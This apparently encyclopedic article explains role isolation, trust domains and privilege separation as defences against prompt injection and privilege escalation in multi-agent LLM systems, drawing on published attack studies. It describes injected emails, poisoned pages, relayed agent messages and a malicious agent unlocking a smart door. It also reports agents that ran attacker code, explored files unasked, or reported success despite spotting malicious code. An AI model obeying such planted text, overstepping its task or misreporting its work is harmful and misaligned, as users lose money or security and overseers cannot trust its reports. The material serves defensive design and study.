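# Role-isolated trust domains against privilege escalation in multi-agent LLM systems

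## What role isolation is and why agents need it

Role isolation is a way of designing systems built on large language models so that one model reads text from untrusted sources and a different model can spend money, delete files or send messages. The designer splits a job among several agents. An agent is a language model with its own context, meaning the text it receives as input, and a set of tools it may call. An agent's role is its assigned task together with the tools, data and credentials the task needs. Ordinary software called the harness builds the agents' contexts, passes their messages and executes their tool calls. A trust domain is a group of components that share one level of trust and one set of permissions, and the harness controls what crosses its boundary.

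Role isolation is a response to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. If those instructions cause an action that the attacker has no permission to perform, the result is privilege escalation. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), an early paper on indirect prompt injection, demonstrated the attack on purpose-built applications and on real systems such as Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OWASP, a foundation that publishes rankings of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the vulnerabilities of systems based on language models.

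### How an agent acts

A hypothetical small firm has a bookkeeping assistant. The owner types a request to pay this week's invoices. The inbox holds the invoices and an email, apparently from one of the suppliers, asking the firm to update that supplier's bank details. The email may be genuine, since suppliers do change banks. In the simplest design, a single agent does all the work, with tools to read mail, edit supplier records and make transfers.

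Such an agent runs in a loop, which *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes step by step. The context begins with a system prompt, where the developer describes the agent's job and lists its tools, followed by the owner's request. The harness sends this context to the model, which returns either a final answer or a tool call, a piece of text that names a tool and fills in its arguments. If the model returns a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. In the bookkeeping case, the first call fetches the inbox, so by the time the model produces a call to the transfer tool, its input contains the text of every email, including the one about the bank details.

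Real harnesses put much more into the context than that. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examines coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, whose harnesses draw on files of earlier dialogue, configuration, facts about the computing environment and "skills", which are packaged instructions that an agent can discover and load during a run. An agent may also save its context to storage as memory and resume from it later, so text it receives one day can still be part of its input days later.

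### Why a stranger's text can steer a tool

Jacob and colleagues write the basic operation as F(p‖d), where F is the model, p is the prompt that describes the task, d is the data to work on, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. A conventional computer can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute anything stored there, but a language model has no corresponding mechanism for its input. Kim and colleagues point out that every input token (a word or fragment of a word) can contribute to the output. The output includes the next tool call, so any token can affect which tool the model picks and what goes into each argument. A designer cannot easily measure how much a given email contributed, because that typically requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not allow.

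Harnesses divide the context into messages with different privilege roles, so that the developer's instructions are supposed to outrank a tool's output. Yet *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) argues that the user's request, the skill, the tool's interface and the tool's output all enter planning with equal standing, and that any of them can fill any field of a decision. These descriptions are compatible because the role label is itself part of the input, and the model gives it weight because of training. The model may well follow the owner's request over an instruction in a low-ranking message, but no code in the harness enforces this.

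A stranger who cannot access a firm's bank account can send an email that an agent with access takes as input. Kim and colleagues observe that agents by default run as a single principal, meaning the system assigns all permissions to one party, and that every tool stays open to them even after an attacker's text has entered the context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly reports that, in the agents it studied, successive tool calls left their intermediate results in one shared context, where the output of one could influence the next. None of these agents had a deliberate isolation policy, though summarising an overlong context sometimes produced a little isolation by accident.

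The email does not need to contain anything that looks like a command. Kim and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, where the planted text instructs the agent, from data injection, where it only supplies information that the agent then acts on. In their example, a user asks an agent to find and follow a program's installation guide, and the agent fetches the guide from a fake repository. An email that states a false account number would also be data injection. Jacob and colleagues exclude such misleading content from their threat model because it does not alter the model's underlying task. That is a defensible way to limit a research problem, but the firm would still lose the money. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise warns that an agent that follows no outside instructions can still use a poisoned value in a tool's arguments. Teaching a model to tell instructions from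 data would therefore solve only part of the problem, even if it worked perfectly.

### Several agents and what passes between them

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, notes that when agents exchange messages and divide work, there are more places where data can be read, written or transmitted. Where those places are depends on the layout, meaning how the agents are connected. In one common layout, an orchestrator agent divides a task, assigns the parts to worker agents and collects their reports, so its context gradually fills with text from all of them. In a peer-to-peer layout, agents write to one another directly, and text can pass through several before reaching one with a dangerous tool. In a broadcast layout, every message goes to every agent at once. In every layout, the harness appends one agent's message to another agent's context, where it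 becomes input like any other.

The bookkeeping assistant can be rebuilt with an orchestrator. A mail reader goes through the inbox, a planner receives the owner's request and assigns the work, and a payment agent makes transfers and edits supplier records. The mail reader is meant to be a quarantined agent, which reads untrusted text and has few or no permissions. The payment agent is meant to be a privileged agent, which may call sensitive tools and stays away from untrusted text. But if the mail reader copies emails word for word into its report, and the planner copies the report into its instructions, the stranger's sentences still reach the payment agent, and splitting the work among three agents has not protected the firm. Dividing the work is useful only together with rules about permissions and messages. Designers of agent systems have mostly drawn on much older work for these rules.

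### The older ideas

The principle of least privilege, formulated by the mid-1970s, holds that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. A program that reads mail, for example, needs access to the inbox but not to the bank account. An attacker can still deceive that program, but its restricted privileges limit what the deception can achieve.

Privilege separation builds that principle into the structure of a program. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, applied it to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers. An unprivileged process handled all network traffic and sent requests for privileged operations to a second process, the monitor. The monitor checked each request against a table of those allowed at that stage of the login, and shut down if the request was not listed. It kept the secret signing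 key to itself and returned only signatures. The conversion changed about 950 of some 44,000 existing lines, added about 3,000, and left roughly two thirds of the code, libraries included, running without special privilege. Login times barely changed. The separation would also have contained several serious flaws in earlier versions, including some that were still unknown when it was developed.

Jacob and colleagues trace the division into privileged and quarantined agents back to this design, and it persists in recent systems such as the one proposed in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The analogy is weaker where the two sides communicate. Provos and colleagues warned that an attacker who had captured the unprivileged process would next attack the channel between the two processes, so they kept the permitted requests few and rigid. Agents, by contrast, usually write to each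 other in prose, and the recipient is another language model.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates what can go wrong when a privileged component takes requests, using a story that Hardy calls nearly true. A compiler at a timesharing company had a licence to write in its home directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler's licence allowed it to overwrite the company's billing information. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and could not indicate which one it was using. The term "confused deputy" has since been used for a component with legitimate permissions that is induced to use them on behalf of someone who lacks them. A narrower licence would not have fixed the fault entirely, since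 the user could still have named the statistics file, which the compiler did need to write. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only with the token the user had supplied. The payment agent would be a confused deputy if it used the owner's authority to change the supplier's record at a stranger's request.

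Someone or something has to check such requests. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson faulted one commercial operating system of the day as too large to meet the last requirement, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. A language model with billions of parameters is far less suitable as a reference monitor, and its behaviour depends on input that the attacker may have written. The harness code that every tool call passes through is a much better choice, provided that it stays short.

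The last of the borrowed ideas concerns where information may flow. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), the work of K. J. Biba, gives every program s and every piece of data o an integrity level, il, which expresses how far one may rely on it. The strict version of Biba's rule has three conditions:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s);
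- s₁ may invoke s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

Together, the first two rules guarantee that no chain of reads and writes can move information from a lower level to a higher one. The third prevents a less trusted program from invoking a more trusted one. However, these restrictions also make much data unreadable to the most trusted programs. Under the strict rule, a highly trusted payment program could not read an emailed invoice.

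A variant in the same report, the low-water mark policy, permits the read but then lowers the reader's integrity level to min(il(s), il(o)), the lower of the reader's level and that of the data it read. This fits an agent fairly well, because once the stranger's email is in the context, nobody should trust the agent's next action more than they trust the stranger. Biba disliked that a program could lock itself out of its own work by reading lower-integrity data and could not recover without a restart. An agent in the same position would need a fresh context.

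### Declining a call and lacking the tool

Suppose the mail reader must never make a payment. The designer can instruct or train the model to decline, or leave the transfer tool off the list of tools that the harness will execute for that agent.

Training and system prompts shape an agent's behaviour only probabilistically, as Kim and colleagues observe, so they cannot guarantee that it will decline a dangerous action. Attackers have also found ways around both. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) gave models from three families the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and had them judge 150 cases five times each. Of 2,250 attempted calls, 2,249 completed and 2,164 produced a decision that software could parse. For the other 85 completed calls, the surrounding code would have needed a rule for handling the missing decision.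 The paper insists that a single run of such a test is not a measurement, and argues that the boundary has to be built around the model.

Even a very reliable model is likely to fail under repeated attack. If it resisted each malicious email with probability 0.99, independently of the others, at least one of a hundred emails would succeed with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. An attacker who learned from failed attempts would presumably succeed more often.

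The harness enforces the restriction on which tools an agent can use. The mail reader's model may produce a valid call to the transfer tool, but the harness won't execute it because that tool isn't on the mail reader's list. This holds whatever an email says, and a reviewer can confirm it from the code and the list without having to predict the model's behavior. The harness must check each call against the list before executing it. Deleting the tool's description from the system prompt is not enough, because a model can guess at a tool that nobody has described to it. The guarantee also fails if the harness has a bug, or if the agent has a tool so general, such as a command line, that it can use it to reach the bank or the harness's own settings.

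For the bookkeeping assistant the first design step is therefore a set of lists, which the harness enforces:

| Agent | Tools the harness executes for it | What enters its context |
|---|---|---|
| Mail reader | Read the inbox; report to the planner | The planner's assignment; every email |
| Planner | Send messages to the other two agents | The owner's request; the mail reader's reports |
| Payment agent | Make transfers; edit supplier records | The planner's instructions |

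With these lists in place, no email can make the mail reader pay anyone. But the payment agent still needs the transfer tool to pay invoices. The mail reader can still report the new account number to the planner in the stranger's words, and the planner can still pass it to the payment agent, the only agent that can send money to that account.

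## Stating the threat model: who attacks, by what route, and what counts as escalation

A threat model is a written statement of who may attack a system, what the attacker can reach, and which outcomes count as a successful attack. Without one, two engineers can disagree about whether the same run of the bookkeeping assistant went wrong. The owner asked it to pay this week's invoices, and it changed a supplier's account number because of an email. Whether that is a breach depends on who sent the email and what the owner's request covered. Researchers have proposed definitions of privilege escalation that give these facts different weight. The attacks are easier to describe, and several groups have demonstrated them on systems without isolation.

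### Demonstrations on undefended systems

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a search agent gets a smart lock agent to unlock a user's front door. The attack runs on AIOS-AutoGen, a platform where agents run side by side, like apps on an operating system, and can broadcast messages to all the others. The smart lock agent is already on the system when the user installs a web browser application from a third-party repository. The application comes with a search agent that has a Google search tool. The search agent's system prompt, which the user cannot see, includes an instruction to ask the lock agent to open the front door before any search. When the user next requests a search, the search agent broadcasts a request for help with the door, and the lock agent calls its unlocking tool.

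Tool lists like those in the bookkeeping assistant's first design step would not have stopped this attack, because the search agent never had the unlocking tool and every agent called only tools on its own list. The lock agent was a confused deputy. Ji and colleagues found that even an honest search agent will start the same chain if an attacker plants the instruction in content it retrieves. They also attacked standard AutoGen and a version of the MetaGPT framework in which agents write to each other directly. These attacks are proofs of concept, so they show that the route exists but not how often it works.

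Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, measured success rates for a related attack in which all the agents are honest. The user makes an ordinary request, such as to look at a web page. The page contains text that imitates an error report, and a worker agent passes it to the orchestrator as if it described how the task had gone. Orchestrators rely on such reports to decide which agent to call next, so the orchestrator tries to get round the supposed error and, in doing so, has another agent run the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues call such status reports metadata, to distinguish them from the content the user wanted.

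They tested Crew AI, MetaGPT and AutoGen, the last with three different orchestrators, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini 1.5 models, with ten runs of every variant. Averaged over the models, the web attack succeeded in 45 to 64 per cent of runs, depending on the orchestrator. That range is approximate, because the per-model rates printed for AutoGen have simple means of about 67 to 77 per cent, higher than the averages printed beside them. Three older templates for indirect prompt injection succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time where the researchers tried them. This shows that imitating a status report made a large difference, not that indirect prompt injection fails against such systems. The new attack is also indirect prompt injection in the broad sense, because it plants instructions in a page.

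GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user asked for it directly, but it did so in 58 to 90 per cent of runs under the web attack. Refusals by single agents did not protect the system either. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the attacker's program, the file-reading agent then wrote one with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent identified the code as malicious but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to proceed.

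Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether a model treats a request differently when it comes from another agent. They gave 18 models access to a command line and tried to make each install malware. The request came from the user, from a poisoned document that the agent retrieved, or from a second agent that had read such a document. Of the 18 models, 17 complied with the user, 15 with the document and all 18 with the other agent. A model counted as vulnerable if any attempt succeeded across six prompts with up to three runs each, so these figures are not attack success rates.

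Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models which resist a user or a document will follow commands from a peer agent. Only three of the eighteen models support this, since the other fifteen failed on every route. Llama 4 resisted both the user and the document, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted only the document. The peer test also changed more than who made the request. The peer's message contained the command without the urgent demands that surrounded it in the prompt and the document, and the receiving agent's whole job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. Perhaps these models would accept a plainly worded command from anyone. The cause hardly matters to a designer, because a payment agent also receives plainly worded instructions from a planner and exists to carry them out.

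In a further test on three of the models, narrower tools blocked the attack only in some cases. When the only tool was a wrapper around ping, a utility that checks a network connection, the attack still worked from the user and from the document because the wrapper let extra commands through. It failed between agents because the receiving agent extracted only the network address it needed. When the tool instead wrapped a program with an option for running other programs, the attack between agents worked again on all three models.

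*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents attack demonstrations built with Google's Agent Development Kit. It gives no success rates but covers more attack routes. In one demonstration, the web agent has an extra tool with a reassuring name that inserts an attacker's instructions into its results when it encounters certain content. In another, a model screens content from the web, and the attacker bypasses it by putting the instructions in a web address that the user pastes in. Others exploit an agent's memory, or a loop in which one agent writes pages for another to read. Trail of Bits concludes that adding agents usually multiplies uncertainty, and advises developers to ask first whether they need several agents.

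These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. The attack routes come from how the systems pass messages, so using a newer model does not remove them.

### The attacker's routes

Ji and colleagues derive a list of routes from a formal model of what goes into an agent and what comes out. Users, tools and document databases supply the input, and the agent's output consists of tool calls and messages to other agents. Each of these gives the attacker a route:

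- A malicious user can write harmful instructions into the request itself, which is direct prompt injection.
- Indirect prompt injection can arrive in the result of a tool call.
- It can also arrive in a passage that the agent retrieves from a database.
- One agent can send another a message telling it to use its tools, which makes the recipient a confused deputy.
- An agent from an unverified third party can make unauthorised tool calls itself.

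An attack can combine several routes. The smart lock case used an untrusted agent and a message between agents. The email about bank details would combine a tool's result with messages between agents.

The attacker in this threat model knows the system's architecture and tools, but cannot alter the models or interfere with the system while it runs. Lupinacci and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less and cannot inspect the models or the retrieval method. A designer should plan for the better-informed attacker, because a defence that depends on keeping the layout of the agents secret fails once someone reveals that layout.

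*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives a finer list. Its test system had six agents that analysed financial documents, with system prompts telling them to reject unauthorised requests. For each of 14 attack vectors, Paul and Nandy prepared 50 attacks, ran them with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest rate among the three models.

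| Where the attack enters | Vectors, with the highest success rate | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding the orchestrator's instructions (22%); imitating a privileged role (18%); redefining the task midway (16%) | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents (48%); poisoned responses from outside services (44%); poisoned tool descriptions (42%); new output fields that contain instructions (38%) | 43% |
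| Messages between agents | Instructions in an agent's reply (36%); imitation of system messages (34%); long replies that crowd out the receiver's instructions (28%); requests outside the intended chain of delegation (26%) | 31% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | Sending a task to the wrong agent (32%); corrupting the combined result (28%); preventing the job from ending (24%) | 28% |

This list gives more detail about messages and the orchestrator than the one by Ji and colleagues. An attacker who cannot get the payment agent to act improperly might get the planner to send the job to an agent with fewer checks. The orchestrator is a named target of nine vectors in the paper's table but eight in its text. However, Paul and Nandy assume that the attacker controls only content, never an agent, which leaves out the malicious search agent. Their averages also don't describe any single system,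 because each rate may come from a different model.

The evaluation counted an attack as successful when an agent acted outside its permitted scope. This criterion suits a compliance agent that suddenly runs code, but it fits the bookkeeping assistant badly, because its payment agent is allowed to edit supplier records and make transfers. If that agent enters a thief's account number and pays him, it may have stayed within its scope, and the attack would then not count as successful.

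### Three definitions of escalation

Ji and colleagues define escalation by comparison with what the user's request requires. Let q be the request and T_q the smallest set of actions that fulfils it. Let Tₐ(i) be the set of actions that agent a issues at step i of the run. Privilege escalation has occurred if

∃ i, a, τ such that τ ∈ Tₐ(i) and τ ∉ T_q.

In words, some agent has done something the request did not need. An action τ is either a tool call with all its arguments or a message from one agent to another. A transfer to the right account and the same transfer to the wrong account are therefore different actions, and only one can belong to T_q. Because messages count as actions, the escalation in the smart lock case began with the search agent's broadcast, before the lock agent had done anything.

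Kim and colleagues start from the attacker. In their account, escalation happens when an outsider who can only supply data gains access to the user's private data, or causes an action that requires the user's permission. The event to look for is untrusted data reaching a privileged operation. They state this in words, but one can write it as

∃ d, τ such that d ∈ D_untrusted, τ ∈ Θ_privileged and d ⇝ τ,

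where D_untrusted is the set of untrusted data, Θ_privileged is the set of privileged tool calls, and d ⇝ τ means that d influenced τ. The influence can take two forms. In an unsafe data flow, untrusted content ends up in an argument, as when an agent searches for news and emails a summary that includes an attacker's phishing link. In an unsafe control flow, the content determines which action the agent takes next. Kim and colleagues also worry about untrusted data in the final answer, since the user may act on it.

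The definition in Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, concerns the principals behind the data. For an action a at time t in a run e, let I(e, a) be the set of principals whose input influenced the action, and let P_t(u, a) mean that principal u has permission for that action at that time. The action escalates privilege if and only if

∃ u ∈ I(e, a) such that ¬P_t(u, a).

An action is an escalation if even one principal who influences it lacks permission for it. In Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. There is no escalation if both of them may update the record. If Ben may not, the update is an escalation even when his report is accurate and he meant no harm. Influence includes affecting the choice of tool, recipient or next step, as well as the content of an argument. The action a is a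 kind of operation without its argument values. Permission to make transfers therefore doesn't establish that a particular amount or recipient is safe, so a system needs a separate check on arguments.

### The email under each definition

Suppose the email is forged, and the assistant enters the false account number in the supplier's record and pays the invoice into that account. The change to the record is escalation under all three definitions. The owner asked the assistant to pay invoices, which did not require a thief's account number. The email was untrusted data and reached a privileged operation. The sender influenced the change without having permission to edit the firm's records. The payment is also escalation under each definition, for similar reasons.

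If the supplier really has changed banks, the definitions give different results. The minimal set for paying the invoices may now include the change, because a payment to a closed account would fail. But untrusted data has still reached a privileged operation, and the supplier still has no permission to edit records, so the change counts as escalation under the other two definitions. Under those two, so does paying an ordinary invoice, since the amount due comes from an outsider and influences a transfer that the outsider could not make himself. A firm that applied either one without refinement could not let the assistant pay anyone who sends invoices by email. It could instead treat payments to an account already on file as a separate operation, which suppliers may prompt, and give them no permission over the account number.

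They also disagree about an attacker who uses a permission he already has. Suppose a clerk who may edit the firm's supplier records emails the assistant the number of his own private account. The owner and the clerk are the only principals who influenced the resulting change, and both have permission to make it, so it is not an escalation under the definition in *Conflux*. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt explicitly accept this consequence, since they aim to prevent people from gaining authority, not to prevent every harmful use of it. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, the change is an escalation because paying the invoices did not require it. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the firm decides to treat a clerk's email as trusted.

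| Case | Outside the minimal set? | Untrusted data reaches a privileged operation? | Influencing principal lacks permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email changes a supplier's account number | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clerk who may edit records emails a false account number | Yes | Only if the firm treats the clerk's email as untrusted | No |
| The owner asks the assistant to enter the new number from a supplier's genuine email | No | Yes | Yes, unless the supplier may edit its own record |
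| The assistant deletes a record by mistake before reading any email | Yes | No | No, if the owner may delete records |

The definition based on the minimal set is closest to the ordinary idea of an assistant that does only what it should. It also counts simple mistakes as escalation, which Ji and colleagues deal with by assuming that agents overstep only when an attacker's input prompts them. The other two definitions depend on where the influence came from, so they don't cover an agent that makes an honest mistake or acts dishonestly on its own.

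### What a running system can check

To apply the minimal-set definition during a run, the harness would need an oracle that supplies the correct set of actions. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this set is often unknown in advance. In the bookkeeping case, identifying it would require knowing whether the supplier had really changed banks, which is what the firm is unsure about. There may not be a unique smallest set either, since the assistant could pay two invoices in either order or reach the same result with different tools. Their framework for running systems therefore enforces rules about the attributes of agents and tools, and never computes T_q. The definition is well suited to scoring tests, because whoever writes each case decides what the correct actions are and can compare them with what the agents did.

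The harness can check Kim and colleagues' definition if someone has labelled the data sources as trusted or untrusted and the tools as privileged or unprivileged. To check the definition in *Conflux*, it needs a record of who supplied each input and a table of permissions. Neither check can observe how an input really influences a model, so the harness has to approximate this, most simply by treating everything in an agent's context as an influence on its next action. This is safe as long as the harness records every principal who really had an influence, but it also produces false alarms. If the agent that makes payments has read a newsletter, the newsletter's publisher counts as an influence on the next transfer, even if the newsletter had nothing to do with it.

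Buckley and Schroeder de Witt show that these records have to come from outside the model. The model can receive exactly the same text in two runs, even though the text's author has permission for the requested action in only one. A deterministic defence that sees only the text and the user's request must make the same decision both times, so it will either admit the unauthorised action or refuse the authorised one. A better model would not help, because the information it needs is missing from its input.

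For the bookkeeping assistant, the second design step is to write these choices down:

| Item | Entry in the threat model |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone who can send the firm an email, including a real supplier |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which agents there are, how they are connected and which tools they have |
| Routes | Emails in the inbox, and the messages between agents that repeat their contents |
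| Protected operations | Changing a supplier's account number; paying into an account on file; paying into any other account |
| Escalation during a run | A protected operation influenced by someone who has no permission for it |
| Escalation in a test | A protected operation that the author of the test did not list as correct |
| Left to other controls | A clerk who misuses a permission of his own |

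Without the last entry, the firm could mistake a defence against outsiders for a defence against fraud. Guarding against dishonest clerks requires controls that long predate agents, such as a second signature.

### Assumptions to write down

Every guarantee about such a system depends on conditions that the system does not establish. The first is that its tools work as described. Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier, and Kim and colleagues assume that the developers have implemented them correctly. This excludes the tool with the reassuring name in the Trail of Bits demonstration and, at least where the attacker supplies the tool, the poisoned tool descriptions in Paul and Nandy's list. A tool can also break the assumption without any malice, as the ping wrapper did by letting extra commands through. The firm would be relying on its transfer tool to pay only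 the account named in the call, and on its mail tool to return each email unaltered.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also assume that the harness is intact, meaning that the attacker cannot alter the permission table, the code that makes the decision, or the records of who supplied what. They further require that the action executed is the one the code approved, with no opportunity to change it in between. The assumption excludes harness bugs, agents with command-line access to the harness's settings, and stolen administrator passwords.

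Ji and colleagues' assumption that agents overstep only in response to an attacker is harder to accept. Triedman and colleagues asked an AutoGen system to describe a harmless file in the same directory as several attack files. After finishing the task, the system explored the directory unasked, found one of the attack files and executed it. The attacker's text did the damage, but it did not cause the agents to explore the directory. A designer who adopts the assumption should therefore limit what agents can reach as well as what other people can send them.

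Provenance is accurate when the records name every principal who influenced an action. The obvious way for this to fail is forgery. If the mail tool identifies senders by the address displayed in the email, a stranger can be recorded as the supplier and receive the supplier's permissions. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give a subtler example, in which an attacker who controls a message gateway forwards a harmless message from a trusted principal and suppresses another that contradicts it. The records correctly name the author of the message that arrived but omit the attacker, whose selection changed what the model did. In the firm's case, someone who controls the spam filter could let through a supplier's genuine old email about a planned change of bank and hold back the later one cancelling it.

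The remaining assumption is that principals do not collude. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android, where one app may have permission to read a user's mail credentials and another to use the internet. Together they can send the credentials to an outsider, which neither could do alone. Two agents from the same dishonest developer could divide a theft in the same way. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt treat collusion between individually authorised principals as a separate matter of policy, because their definition examines permissions one principal at a time. If the firm required one clerk to propose a new account number and another to approve it, two dishonest clerks could satisfy the rule together, and every principal influencing the change would have permission.

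## Dividing roles, tools and credentials

A designer can use the attacker and the protected operations in the threat model to work out which agent should hold which tool. The governing rule is that no agent may both read text that an attacker can write and hold a tool that can do harm. Applying it takes care because harmful tools and attacker-writable text are not always easy to recognise.

### Sorting the tools and the data

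The procedure starts with a list of tools, sorted by the worst thing each could do. Ji and colleagues offer usable criteria for this. A tool's sensitivity is high if it may cause irreversible harm, financial loss or danger to someone's safety, moderate if it may affect the user's status or the system's integrity without direct harm, and low if the risk is negligible. The transfer tool and the tool that edits supplier records both rate as high.

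A language model can draft these ratings, but a person should review them. Ji and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators independently label the same 80 tools on five attributes. Their agreement (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.95 overall but 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five. For example, o1 rated a tool that opens web pages low, while the annotators rated it moderate because it could lead a user to a phishing site.

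The designer needs to split some tools before assigning them. The firm's transfer tool accepts any account number, so it can pay both accounts on file and other accounts, and the threat model treats these as separate operations. The designer can replace it with a tool that takes a supplier's name and an amount and looks up the account on file. No agent then needs the power to pay other accounts, and the owner can make those payments himself on the bank's website.

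The second list covers data sources, sorted by who can write to them. Anyone can write to the inbox. Whoever makes a payment writes the reference line that appears in the bank's transaction list, so a stranger could place a sentence there by sending the firm a penny. Supplier records may contain text from an email that a clerk once pasted into a notes field. Tool descriptions also belong on the list, since the tool's supplier writes them and they enter the context.

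The designer then compares the lists. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler does this with a matrix of data sources and "sinks", meaning whatever consumes a model's output. The aim is to find sources that an attacker can write to and whose text reaches a sink the attacker wants to influence.

Messages between agents complicate the search. Let S(a) be the sources that agent a reads directly, and M(a) the agents whose messages enter its context. Then the full set of sources that can reach a is

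R(a) = S(a) ∪ ⋃ R(b), taken over all b in M(a).

If U is the set of attacker-writable sources, H the set of harmful tools and T(a) the tools of agent a, the rule requires for every agent that

R(a) ∩ U = ∅ or T(a) ∩ H = ∅.

The bookkeeping assistant's first design step breaks this rule because the planner can relay the mail reader's reports to the payment agent, so R(payment agent) includes every email. The designer has to remove that path or restrict what can pass along it.

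As a final check, Brauchler recommends imagining an attacker in place of each model that receives untrusted data and asking what the attacker could do with its tools and credentials. This assumption is realistic, because when Hu and colleagues attacked the half of their system that reads untrusted text, it copied the attacker's chosen words into its message to the privileged half in every single-turn trial. An attacker who controlled the mail reader could not move money, but could pass the contents of the inbox to a stranger if the reader could also send mail or fetch web pages, so it should have neither tool.

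### Why a role needs its own tools and its own credential

If a developer gives a mail reader and a payment agent different system prompts but the same tools, their roles exist only as text in the models' input, and both agents belong to one trust domain. An attacker who hijacks the mail reader through an email can then use the transfer tool directly. Models are also poor at limiting themselves to the tools they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test on 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases, although a less privileged one would have sufficed.

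Tool lists also have to stay fixed. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools on outside servers. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers over 90 tools, and that almost all host programs automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. An update could therefore give a read-only agent a tool for deleting repositories without anyone approving it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a remedy developed for Google's mail, calendar and file servers. The host checks each call against that server's closed list of permitted tools before running it, so a new tool stays unavailable until someone adds it to the list.

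A fixed list controls only what the harness will execute. The bank or mail provider decides whether to accept a request based on the credential sent with it, usually an access token. If all the tools share one token with the owner's full rights, a flaw in the mail tool can expose the bank account. If the mail tool has its own token that only permits reading mail, the bank would refuse its requests even if the harness had a bug. An attacker would have to defeat both checks, which run on different organisations' computers.

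Separate tokens offer little protection if they are all stored in the same place. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes a compromised server that gets an agent to call a tool for printing environment variables, the settings that a program inherits when it starts. Developers often keep keys there, so one call can reveal the credentials for a model provider, a cloud account and a database. The catalogue recommends restricting which components can reach the credential store and using short-lived tokens. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, describes tokens that work for only one tool and grant narrow rights, such as read-only access.

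The models never need credentials in their context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tests a design in which the agent names a connector and trusted code attaches the credential for the address configured for that connector. Because the secret never enters the context, it cannot appear in a model's report.

All this works only if services check tokens correctly, and many do not. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) identified 7,973 live remote servers and manually tested 119 that used OAuth, a common standard for granting programs limited access to an account. All 119 had at least one flaw, and the study found 325 in total. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), MCP also had not fully standardised how a server authenticates itself to the service behind it. The mail reader's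 token might permit only reading while the MCP server holds a key to the whole mailbox. Only the server's code then prevents the mail reader from doing more than reading. The firm should therefore get a read-only credential from the mail provider itself where it can.

### Drawing the line by step

A designer can apply the rule by separating the step that reads from the step that acts. In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) measured the effect of this separation on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The reader agent receives raw emails and has one tool, which stores a summary. The actor agent can fetch that summary, send email and store a result, but it never receives the raw emails.

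The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge in which participants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Of 461,640 submissions, 41,173 had succeeded in the challenge's first phase, and 22,899 remained after Cheng and Tsao removed duplicates. They ran them all against a single OpenClaw agent that used gpt-5-mini and had no added defences. The 649 attacks that succeeded (2.83 per cent) became the test set.

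Cheng and Tsao compared this baseline with three other configurations. The first kept the single agent but required it to write its summary as JSON, a text format with named fields, in this case for the sender, subject, body summary and action items. The second split the work between reader and actor without requiring JSON, and the third, the full pipeline, did both. In the table, "document retrieval" means that the assistant also used passages fetched from a database.

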